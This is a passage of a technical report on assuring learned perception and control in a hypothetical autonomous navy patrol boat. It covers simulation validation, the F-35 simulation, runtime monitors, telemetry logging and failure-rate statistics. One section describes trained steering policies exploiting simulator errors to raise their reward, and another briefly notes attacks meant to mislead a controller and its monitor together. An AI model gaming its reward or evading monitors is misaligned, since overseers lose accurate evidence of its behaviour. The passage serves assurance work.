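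The pairs can also be used to correct the results of further simulated runs, a method statisticians call prediction-powered inference. If the model detects 97 per cent of kayaks in 10,000 further simulated approaches, subtracting the 6-point gap gives an estimate of 91 per cent at sea, with a margin of about 4.3 points. The 200 live approaches alone gave 90 per cent with a margin of about 4.2, so the simulated runs did not improve the estimate. If the simulator had reproduced 16 of the 20 live misses and produced only two that did not happen at sea, the margin would fall to about 2.5 points, which would otherwise take some 550 live approaches. The correction works only if the matched approaches are a fair sample of the situations in the larger set, so 200 runs in daylight cannot correct 10,000 runs at night.

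### Outside the tested conditions

Simulation is often needed most in the conditions with the fewest live data to check it against. Suppose the next version of the simulator closely matches results at sea in clear weather and light fog, down to a visibility of 1,000 metres, but the navy also needs results at 600 metres. More runs in clear weather would not help, because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about thicker fog, and only data from those conditions can reduce it.

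The Department of Defense asks planners to collect live data in a way that minimises extrapolation, and it accepts that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation. Simulation can help choose the conditions for live runs. If simulated detections barely change with wave height but fall steeply when visibility drops below 800 metres, the navy should send its test kayak out in thick fog.

The manual also allows testers to extrapolate from physical laws or other well-established knowledge if they quantify the uncertainty. Fog is a good candidate because a physical law describes how it reduces the contrast that reaches the camera. If visibility means the distance at which 5 per cent of an object's contrast remains, then in daytime fog with 600 metres of visibility, a kayak keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast at 300 metres and 8 per cent at 500. But no comparable law describes how the learned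 model responds as contrast falls between those values. It may detect kayaks well down to 12 per cent and then miss nearly all of them. Physics can therefore support the simulated input to a learned component, but testers still have to measure the model's response to real images.

Testers could also validate the parts separately. They could measure the camera's noise on a bench, the boat's motion in a wave tank and the fog in a laboratory chamber, then check the connections between the parts, which may rest on different assumptions. If the fog program defines visibility by 5 per cent contrast and the camera program uses 2 per cent, the combined picture will be wrong even though each program can be correct alone.

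### The reality gap for learned perception and control

The difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the world is often called the reality gap. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense attributes it to simulations that fail to account for real-world uncertainties, interactions or the behaviour of cooperating systems. The department also cites differences in how simulation platforms such as Unity and Unreal Engine handle rotations, and errors that can arise when these platforms are linked to live equipment. More detailed physics also takes longer to compute, so developers trade realism for speed.

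For perception models, testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by comparing pairs of images. For example, they can take a real picture of a kayak at a known position, render the same scene in the simulator and compare the model's detection scores for the two. Repeating this over thousands of pairs shows whether the gap grows with distance, fog or glare. Judging realism by eye is a poor substitute, since the model may rely on a texture that people ignore.

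Control needs a different measurement, because each action changes what the boat meets next and small errors build up. Testers can record the rudder and throttle commands from a real run, give the same commands to the simulated boat and measure how far the two tracks drift apart. A simulated boat that is 2 metres off after five seconds might be 20 metres off after the 19 seconds available for avoiding a collision. Because the commands are identical, the error must come from the simulated boat, its starting position or the simulated water.

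Even a small error in the simulator can matter a great deal if the steering is learned. Training by trial and reward produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that tends to exploit anything in the simulator that raises its reward. Suppose the simulated boat needs 180 metres to turn clear of a kayak, the real one needs 200, and the reward is higher for shorter journeys. Training will then favour a policy that holds its course until 185 metres and turns hard. At sea, the boat would turn too late and hit some kayaks that it would have avoided in the simulator.

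Ordinary validation can miss simulator errors that a learned policy exploits. If human helmsmen steered the matched runs, they probably turned early and gently, and the simulator may represent gentle turns very well. Training favours the manoeuvres that score best in simulation, and some may score well only because the simulator is wrong about them. Testers therefore need live data on the manoeuvres the policy uses, which may change after retraining. Developers can reduce the problem by randomly varying the simulated turning circle, drag and wind during training, so that the policy cannot rely on any single error. Testing on a separately written simulator also helps, unless both simulators contain the same error.

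### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The main defence example of simulation replacing live trials is the F-35 fighter. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots fly simulated F-35s against modern aircraft and air defences that open-air ranges do not have. The example shows what validating a combat simulation involves, but it is weak evidence about learned models because the pilots make the decisions.

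The F-35 test plan required 64 mission trials in the simulation, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The trials took years to arrange. In 2015 the programme office moved the work from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, to a government team, and the schedule then slipped several times. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reports that in August 2020 the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities. By April 2022 approval for full-rate production was more than ten years behind the original plan. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) attributes this delay largely to problems in developing the simulator.

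The team validated the simulation by comparing it with data from F-35 flight tests, both for individual components and for the whole system, according to DOT&E. The programme's executive committee accredited it "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the report for fiscal 2023, lists 65 remaining deficiencies measured against the simulation's requirements, some in the simulated F-35 and others in the battlespace and the threats. DOT&E assessed the workarounds and let the trials proceed. Pilots flew 11 trials defending against aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. They finished on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre.

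The simulation added to live testing without replacing it. Schmidt (2024), then the Pentagon's test director, told a House subcommittee that the evaluation had also included 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events, and judged the testing adequate. Schmidt also said that validating the simulation as it changes requires data from an instrumented system for live air combat exercises. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says the simulation made adequate testing possible by providing scenarios with dense threats that testers could not create in open air. DOT&E had championed the simulation, so its assessment is not disinterested.

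"Adequate" describes the testing, not the aircraft. The findings on effectiveness are in a classified report of February 2024. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group critical of the programme, received a redacted copy. According to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, the redactions obscure the overall conclusions. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how far the limitations and the 65 deficiencies affected the results.

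The accreditation also covered one configuration of the aircraft. In August 2024, engineers began installing a simulated F-35 with newer software for the next round of tests. In its report for that year, the test office expected accreditation in fiscal 2026. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the report for fiscal 2025, gives early fiscal 2027 for the Maryland site and the last quarter of fiscal 2027 for Maryland and a second site in Nevada together. It also calls the number of further simulated aircraft under contract unacceptable.

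The patrol boats could not wait two years for each monthly release. Their simulator can run the actual model file, though, so testers do not need to build a simulated copy of each new release. They would still have to repeat the matched comparison, because a retrained model may react to different flaws in the simulated images. They could, within minutes, run the new model on the recordings from the 200 live approaches, but a recording cannot show what would have happened if the boat had turned earlier.

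## What evidence can be collected while the system is running?

A year of patrols gives the navy 20,000 hours of recordings at sea, while 200 live approaches of two minutes each give it less than seven hours. The patrols also include fog, spray and craft that no one staged. But an hour at sea counts as evidence only if someone can later establish which software was running, what the boat met and how the encounter ended.

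### What the boats must log

Suppose a boat passes 15 metres from a kayak at night without turning. To learn from this, investigators need seven kinds of record.

| Record | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Release 7 | Nobody knows which model the result describes |
| Inputs | Camera images and radar returns, with times | Testers cannot replay the encounter on a new model |
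| Internal decisions | A detection score of 0.42, when the model reports only scores above 0.50 | A model failure looks the same as a steering failure |
| Actions | Rudder and throttle commands | Nobody can tell a late turn from a slow one |
| Conditions | Night, visibility 700 metres, waves 0.8 metres | The result cannot count towards any part of the operating domain |
| Operator interventions | A remote operator took the helm | A rescue by the operator looks like a success for the boat |
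| Outcome | Closest distance 15 metres | The hours add up, but nobody knows how many went well |

The log also has to cover uneventful hours. If the navy records only close calls, it cannot calculate how often they happen, or tell whether a month had few of them because the boats operated safely or because they met few kayaks.

Operator interventions make encounters hard to score. If a remote operator takes the helm 260 metres from a kayak, when the boat still has 60 metres in which to start its turn, nobody knows whether it would have turned in time. Counting the encounter as a success could overstate the model's performance, while counting it as a failure could understate it because the operator was cautious. Testers can continue the encounter in the simulator from the recorded position, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

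Storage also limits what can be kept. Ten images a second at half a megabyte each come to 18 gigabytes an hour, or 360 terabytes a year for the fleet. One workable scheme saves everything for a few minutes around alarms, hard turns and radar contacts, plus some randomly chosen minutes from the rest of the patrol. This is better than saving only the images around each detection, which would take little space but leave out every craft the model missed.

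An empty detection report can mean that nothing is on the water or that salt is covering the camera lens. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a learned component explicitly report an "unknown" or degraded status when observations are unavailable or its uncertainty is too high. Their advice is for systems that use large general-purpose models, but it applies equally well to a small camera model.

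### Cognitive instrumentation

In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools built into a system to record how it perceives, reasons and plans, both in tests and in operation. The tools log sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Analysts can use these logs to plot where the system was uncertain. Testers can also vary a scenario and watch how the internal picture changes.

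The main benefit is diagnosis, since the same failure can have several causes. For the missed kayak, a black image would mean the camera failed. If the kayak is visible but the model scored it at 0.05, the training data probably contained too few kayaks like it. If the scores alternated between 0.6 and 0.4, the model never produced the three consecutive reports that the steering program waits for, so the three-report rule needs changing. If the steering program received three reports and held its course anyway, the fault is in ordinary code.

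The department also lists drawbacks: a more complex system, more data than analysts can easily handle, and high engineering costs. It accepts that the records may not make an AI component understandable. A log can show that the model scored a kayak at 0.05, but the thousands of intermediate numbers behind the score do not explain it. The department calls the method "emerging" and says resources for it are lacking. Recording also takes computing time, so the boats should carry the same instruments in service as in testing.

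### Range and sensor checks

Nobody can watch 20,000 hours of video, so the navy needs monitors to pick out the parts worth reviewing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring sensor data, context, the flow of data, the model itself (its response time, for example) and the model's outputs.

The simplest monitors compare measurements with fixed limits. On the patrol boats, one monitor could use instruments other than the camera to check that conditions are within the operating domain's limits, such as the minimum visibility. Others could check the camera for faults. Two identical images in a row suggest a frozen feed, because the sea is always moving, and a blurred patch that stays in one corner for an hour is probably salt. Engineers can write such rules by hand and verify them like ordinary software.

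*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested a range check on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The check accepts an image only if the aircraft's position and attitude are within set limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. It caught 23 per cent of the model's errors, but it also rejected 16 per cent of all images even though the model had handled them correctly. These rejections still have some use, because a breach of the limits means that earlier tests do not cover the situation, whether or not the model is right.

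Range checks miss anything the limits leave out. A new type of inflatable kayak on a calm, clear day would break none of them.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Other monitors compare each image with the training data as a whole. Researchers call an image that differs too much from that data "out of distribution". *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses conformal anomaly detection, which starts with a score for how strange an image looks. One way to get a score is to train a second network to compress the training images and rebuild them. This network rebuilds strange scenes much less accurately than familiar ones, so the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score.

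The developers then calculate the scores α₁ to αₙ for a calibration set, *n* familiar images that they kept out of training. In use, a new image with score α gets the p-value

*p* = (number of calibration images with αᵢ ≥ α) / *n*.

If only 10 of 2,000 calibration images look at least as strange as the new one, *p* is 0.005. If familiar images at sea are statistically like the calibration set, a detector that raises an alarm whenever *p* is below 0.01 will flag about 1 per cent of them, whichever score the developers chose. This threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will flag unfamiliar objects. If the score were based on average brightness, for example, the detector would still flag about 1 per cent of familiar images but overlook most strange craft.

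At ten images a second, a 1 per cent rate means a false alarm about every ten seconds, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine several p-values. A simple version of their method calculates 1/(2√*p*) for each of ten images and multiplies the results. The product is about 0.03 if every *p* is 0.5, and nearly ten million if every *p* is 0.01. One odd image among ordinary ones has little effect, so it takes a run of odd images to trigger the alarm. Successive video images resemble each other, however, so their p-values are not independent, and the 1 per cent guarantee does not apply to the product.

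### Tests in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

Cai and Koutsoukos worked at Vanderbilt University with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Vanderbilt took part in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* gives the programme's goal as "continual assurance", which means that developers assure a system provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating it as the system and its environment change.

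DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes first-phase demonstrations on a taxiing aircraft, an army vehicle and an undersea vehicle. On a small Boeing test aircraft, the software detected and steered around an obstacle, and stopped the aircraft when the camera feed was noisy or obscured. DARPA gave no detection or false-alarm rates for these demonstrations.

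Cai and Koutsoukos did measure such rates, in a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and another controls the brakes. The researchers had trained the distance network on simulated rain from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. The rain exceeded that range in 92 of 200 test runs. In one of those 92 runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

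The detectors raised an alarm in all 92 runs with unfamiliar rain and gave at most two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. The average delay was between 0.6 and 1 second, during which the car travels up to about 28 metres. These results may overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers searched for settings that kept the delay short and do not mention using separate runs for that search. Even with no misses in 92 runs, the true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent.

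Dario and colleagues reported much worse figures in 2026. Their runway model made errors on 20 per cent of 2,212 test images. They combined the range check with a detector of unusual image properties, such as brightness, and a check on the model's internal values. Together, the three checks caught about half of the errors but also needlessly rejected 31 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues concluded that such monitors are not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

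The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Cai and Koutsoukos tested whether a detector could identify, over many images, that the rain had gone outside the training range, while Dario and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect that the model was wrong about a single image. The second task is harder and closer to what the patrol boats need.

When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog, the detector of unusual image properties caught 96 per cent of the model's errors, but only by rejecting 95 per cent of all images. The model was still right about 71 per cent of them. A boat with this detector would stop in almost any thick fog, although its operating domain includes fog. The check on internal values was more selective, but it examines only objects that the model has reported, so it would not catch a kayak that the model missed completely.

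### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector gives mostly false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and 1 per cent of familiar ones, and one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 scenes, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 999 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm is for. If each boat assesses one scene a minute, the fleet gets about 13,000 alarms a year, or 36 a day. An analyst could review that many, and would see 95 per cent of the unfamiliar scenes by looking at about 1 per cent of the material. But a boat that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every hour and a half, nearly always because of a false alarm.

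If the detector raised false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of familiar scenes, about half of its alarms would be correct. The proportion also depends on where the boats go. If a war took them to waters where one scene in ten was unfamiliar, 91 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

### Checks on design assumptions

An unfamiliar scene is not always dangerous. In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. Their method detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch for a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. When the researchers changed the gravity or the pole, the motion often became very unlike the training data while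 the pole stayed up.

Lin and colleagues therefore propose predicting the safety margin itself, such as the distance to an obstacle over the next few seconds. Their method allows for more error after wrong predictions and less after correct ones. But it assumes that the monitor has the exact position of every obstacle. If a patrol boat's camera missed a kayak, the monitor would need radar or another source to detect it.

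A monitor can also check the assumptions behind the design. The requirement for the patrol boats assumes that a boat can turn clear in 200 metres. Weed on the hull might increase that to 230 metres, and a detector of unfamiliar images would not reveal the change. A monitor could compare each recorded turn with the track the designers calculated for the same rudder command, and raise an alarm if the two no longer match.

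Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues tested this idea in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), on a problem from Assured Autonomy in which an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. They formally verified that the vehicle would do so if its position and heading were within a certain region and it moved as their equations predicted. During a run, separate monitors estimate the probability that each of these assumptions holds. Multiplying the estimates gives the confidence that the proof still applies. For example, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

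The team ran the vehicle 194 times in a detailed simulator, where a fin sometimes stuck and limited its turns. The combined monitor gave a randomly chosen safe moment higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 82 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The separate monitors achieved 80 and 66 per cent, so combining them added little to the better one. These figures are not detection rates, because detections and false alarms both depend on how low the confidence must fall before the monitor raises an alarm.

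A monitor that repeats its check every second has many chances to give a false alarm. Newer "anytime-valid" methods limit the chance of any false alarm over a whole run. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), the false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit in all 148 test cases where the design assumptions still held. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the approach to learned functions meant to prove that a system will stay out of unsafe states. False alarms again stayed within the limit, but from the worst starting point they occurred in 11.4 per cent of runs for one of the two monitors and 3.5 per cent for the other. The navy would probably want a lower limit, which would usually delay genuine alarms.

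### Counting near misses

Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a release is safe, so safety engineers also count events that come close to one. For an aircraft that taxis by itself, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) measures failure as straying 2 metres or more from the centreline, while the accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers earlier causes, such as a faulty steering command or centreline markings that the camera cannot see.

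For the patrol boats, the navy might count a near miss whenever radar shows that a boat came within 250 metres of a small craft on a collision course before starting to turn. If this has happened about once every 200 hours, a release that runs for 1,667 hours should have about eight near misses, but only 0.17 dangerous failures if those occur at the permitted rate. The navy should investigate if the next release has 16 or more near misses in that time, because an unchanged near-miss rate would produce that many only about 1 per cent of the time.

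These figures imply 50 near misses for each dangerous failure, but retraining can change that ratio. A new release might detect most craft earlier, halving the near misses, but fail to detect grey kayaks at night, so that the count fell while the danger rose. Logging the cause of each near miss helps, since late detections and slow rudders need different repairs, but the system cannot count a near miss with a kayak that no sensor detects.

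### When nobody knows the outcome

The navy can count the model's detections, but it cannot calculate recall without knowing how many craft were there. If the model misses a kayak and the boat passes 60 metres away without incident, there is usually no trace of the miss in the log. The problem is worse for weapons. If a model identifies a distant vehicle as a tank and a missile destroys it, nobody may be able to inspect the wreck to check.

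Reviewing random recordings is a poor way to find rare failures. The fleet has about 1,000 collision-course encounters a year, and at the permitted rate the model misses the craft in two of them. Analysts who watched a random 1 per cent of the video would see about ten encounters and have a 2 per cent chance of finding a miss.

A second sensor can help estimate how many objects the model misses. Suppose that in one month the radar finds 80 small craft, the camera model finds 90, and 72 appear on both lists. The model found 72 of the radar's 80, or 90 per cent. If the two sensors miss craft independently, the model's overall recall is also 90 per cent, so its 90 detections imply a total of about 100 craft. The two lists together contain 98, so both sensors missed about two. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

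The sensors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a low kayak among waves is hard for both to detect. If both missed the same 12 craft instead of two, the model's true recall would be 82 per cent. Only trials with tracked craft would reveal these shared misses, as with the errors that a model shares with its labellers.

### Gaps in military data

DARPA's programme manager listed communications among the problems that make undersea work harder. Surface boats have better links, but a satellite connection of one megabit a second would carry only 2.5 per cent of the patrol boats' video, and an enemy might jam it. The boats would have to store most recordings until they returned to port. If a boat sank, its stored recordings would be lost, so evidence from the worst runs would be the most likely to be missing. Sending a short record of each alarm as it happens would preserve some of that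 evidence.

Secrecy limits who can use the data that arrive. Recordings can reveal where the boats patrol and which craft the model misses, so the navy has good reason to classify the recordings. Engineers who need the images to retrain the model may then lack clearance to see them, and an independent assessor may receive only a summary.

Peacetime patrols also differ from war. The fleet could spend all 20,000 hours near friendly harbours without meeting attack craft, jamming or smoke.

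Opponents who exploit the model's weaknesses also make earlier results obsolete. If smugglers switch to low grey hulls because the boats turn late for them, last year's detection rate will no longer apply. Opponents might also try to defeat the monitors. Cai and Koutsoukos suggest research into attacks that mislead a controller and its detector of unfamiliar input at the same time.

### The telemetry rule in Instruction 8430.01

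Despite these gaps, US policy now requires testers to use operational data. The Department of War (DoW) instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), numbered 8430.01, took effect on 8 September 2026. It makes DOT&E responsible for requiring testers to accept "operational telemetry as test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity". Telemetry means measurements that a system records or transmits about itself. The requirement also covers validated results from automated tests, security scans and performance data.

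The sensible reading is that testers must accept telemetry if someone has validated it and it represents real operation well enough. However, the sentence does not explicitly make these conditions, and it sets no threshold for sufficient fidelity, so testers will have to decide that case by case. A tester who rejects the patrol boats' logs will probably now have to explain what is wrong with them.

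The instruction also requires measurable performance benchmarks for every AI-enabled capability. Developers must show that the capability meets them before deployment, and monitoring must continue during operation. Even with telemetry, operational tests must still evaluate software in realistic mission environments, and independent government teams must carry out periodic cyber tests. The instruction excludes software funded as research or prototyping until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

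For the patrol boats, the strongest telemetry would be a complete log of a known software release, with radar or another independent source confirming the outcomes. But even a good month would provide few of the encounters that matter most. In 1,667 hours, boats running the release would meet about 83 small craft on a collision course, only one or two of them in fog at night.

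## How much operation does it take to demonstrate a low failure rate?

A month without a dangerous failure proves little about a release of the patrol boats' model. A release that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours on average, the most the navy allows, still has an 85 per cent chance of getting through the 1,667 hours the boats run it in a month without such a failure.

To work out how long the boats must run, assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then

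e^(−λ*T*).

The navy wants a test that unsafe boats would rarely pass. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing boats whose failure rate λ is exactly at the limit, then e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* ≈ 3. *T* hours without a failure therefore rule out rates above about 3/*T* at 95 per cent confidence. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, *T* is about 30,000 hours, which would take ten boats about eighteen months.

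This means that boats worse than the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, not that the boats are 95 per cent likely to be safe.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for ten boats |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | Under two months |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | Eighteen months |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 years |
| One in 1 million | 3 million | 150 years |
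| One in 1 billion | 3 billion | 150,000 years |

A single failure makes the test much longer. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−λ*T*)(1 + λ*T*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* is 4.74. With one failure, the boats therefore need about 47,000 hours, or more than two years, and with two failures they need about 63,000 hours.

The navy has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans for 30,000 clean hours, has one failure, and then extends the test to 47,000 hours. Boats with a failure rate exactly at the limit would get two chances to pass, and their overall chance of passing would rise from 5 per cent to almost 8 per cent.

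Good boats can also fail the test. If they average one dangerous failure in 20,000 hours, which is half the rate the navy allows, they have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without one. For a 90 per cent chance, their failure rate would have to be about one twenty-eighth of the limit. A longer test that allows a few failures would fail fewer good boats, but the navy would wait years for the result.

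Most of those 30,000 hours provide no evidence about the camera model, because a boat meets a small craft on a collision course only once every 20 hours. The useful evidence comes from the 1,500 or so encounters. A trials team could stage that many in 150 nights, at ten a night, but the staged approaches would have to include fog, darkness and low kayaks in the same proportions as real encounters.

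### Two arguments from 1993

Some civil systems have to be far safer than the patrol boats. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

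In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test such a system (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. A precise estimate would require more than one failure, and therefore a longer test.

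Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the testing. If a system needs to respond to only one input a month, and testers can check a response in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs every second and testers cannot run it much faster than real time. Staged approaches for the patrol boats also shorten testing by leaving out the quiet hours between encounters.

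Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long software will keep working after a clean test. If an assessor has no earlier evidence, they calculate the chance of a further *t* hours without failure, after *T* clean hours, as

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

After 30,000 failure-free hours, the patrol boats would have a 75 per cent chance of completing another 10,000 hours without failure and an even chance of completing another 30,000. To have an even chance of completing another billion hours without failure, software must already have run for a billion failure-free hours.

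They also considered other evidence, such as a developer's record, mathematical proofs or several versions of a program that check each other. Each adds some confidence, but they thought even a combination could not raise it by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest requirements demand. Better statistics would not solve the problem either, because there is too little evidence to analyse.

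These arguments apply to extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli class anything between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million as "moderate reliability", and the navy's limit is near the easier end of that range. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects a force from its enemy also makes its equipment more likely to fail. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ten boats could demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours if the navy kept the same release on them for eighteen months, but it replaces the release every month.

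### Counting earlier evidence

When the navy starts counting hours, it already has results from image tests, simulation and trials, which the calculation above leaves out. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor uses them to set a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the count starts, and then updates it with the results from sea. In a simple case, if the earlier evidence is equivalent to 10,000 failure-free hours at sea, the boats need only 20,000 more.

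The US Department of Defense has funded research into such methods. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report that their team developed Bayesian approaches for combining results from contractors' tests, developmental and operational tests, live-fire tests and simulation. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each source, because an hour in a simulator that makes fog too easy to handle is weaker evidence than an hour at sea.

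A strong prior can also account for nearly all of the confidence in a system. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. One prior that allows this conclusion already gives the system a 46 per cent chance of doing so before the test, which adds only four percentage points.

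A prior also has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough to do that. An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that the boats' failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit, but have no opinion about how the remaining 10 per cent is spread. Choosing a convenient curve fills that gap with assumptions, which can strongly affect the result when a test produces few or no failures.

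### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports instead of choosing a full prior distribution. Of the priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

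They compared their results with a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under RAND's method, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe. This is the same 3/*T* rule, with miles in place of hours.

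Zhao and colleagues suppose that developers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and that assessors are 90 per cent confident before road testing that the car meets this goal. If the car then drives without a death, the worst prior that fits this belief puts 90 per cent of the probability on a car that only just meets the goal, and 10 per cent on one very slightly worse than a human driver. A much worse car would be less of a problem for the assessors, because it would probably have had a fatal crash early in the test.

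Let *p* be the limit to demonstrate, ε the developers' goal, θ the assessors' initial confidence in that goal and *c* the confidence they want at the end. To a very close approximation, the number of failure-free miles needed is

*n* = [ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (*p* − ε).

With *c* = 0.95 and θ = 0.9, the numerator is 2.94 − 2.20, or about 0.75. Dividing by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessors start with 10 per cent confidence, the second logarithm is negative and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The two methods give the same figure when the initial confidence is about 50 per cent.

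The same formula applies to the patrol boats. Suppose earlier tests make the assessors 90 per cent confident that the boats have at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, a tenth of the limit. The boats then need about 8,300 hours without a dangerous failure, which takes five months instead of eighteen. To finish within one monthly release, the assessors would have to start with 94 per cent confidence, and the month at sea would raise it to 95.

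A single failure sharply increases the hours of operation required. In the boats' case, if the assessors think that no boat could do better than one failure in 10 million hours, one failure raises the requirement from 8,300 hours to about 77,000, well above the 47,000 hours of the ordinary calculation. This happens because the failure changes the worst prior. Under the new prior, boats that met their goal would be almost perfect, so a failure would be extremely unlikely. A boat that misses the limit is a much more plausible explanation, and it takes many hours without failure to make that explanation unlikely again.

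Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. If one death has occurred, their method requires 3.9 billion miles of driving to show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure rate equally likely requires 1.15 billion. Zhao and colleagues also show that no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the developers' original goal, because the assessors gave no view on lower rates.

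The method depends on justifying the initial 90 per cent, and the developers' record could provide that justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90 per cent. But somebody must first have shown that those eight products met their goals. If the goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers, showing this by the ordinary calculation would require about 27 billion miles without a death for each product.

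Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come instead from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that the method could make testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high. But 90 per cent confidence seems hard to defend for a model whose developers have only simulations and image tests.

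### Reliability growth curves

The calculations so far treat the failure rate as constant, but developers fix faults as they find them. A reliability growth curve describes how the failure rate falls as they do so, and analysts extend the curve to predict future performance.

Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program from an earlier experiment. As its programmers removed six bugs, the program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. The fitted curve is

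*p*ᵢ = e^(0.236 − 1.415*i*),

where *p*ᵢ is the failure probability associated with bug number *i*. Each bug shows itself about a quarter as often as the one before, so the curve predicts a probability of about 0.006 per cent for the seventh.

The progress is slower than it looks, because each bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before. To meet the aviation requirement, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear. This estimate assumes that a trend based on six bugs continues for another 17.

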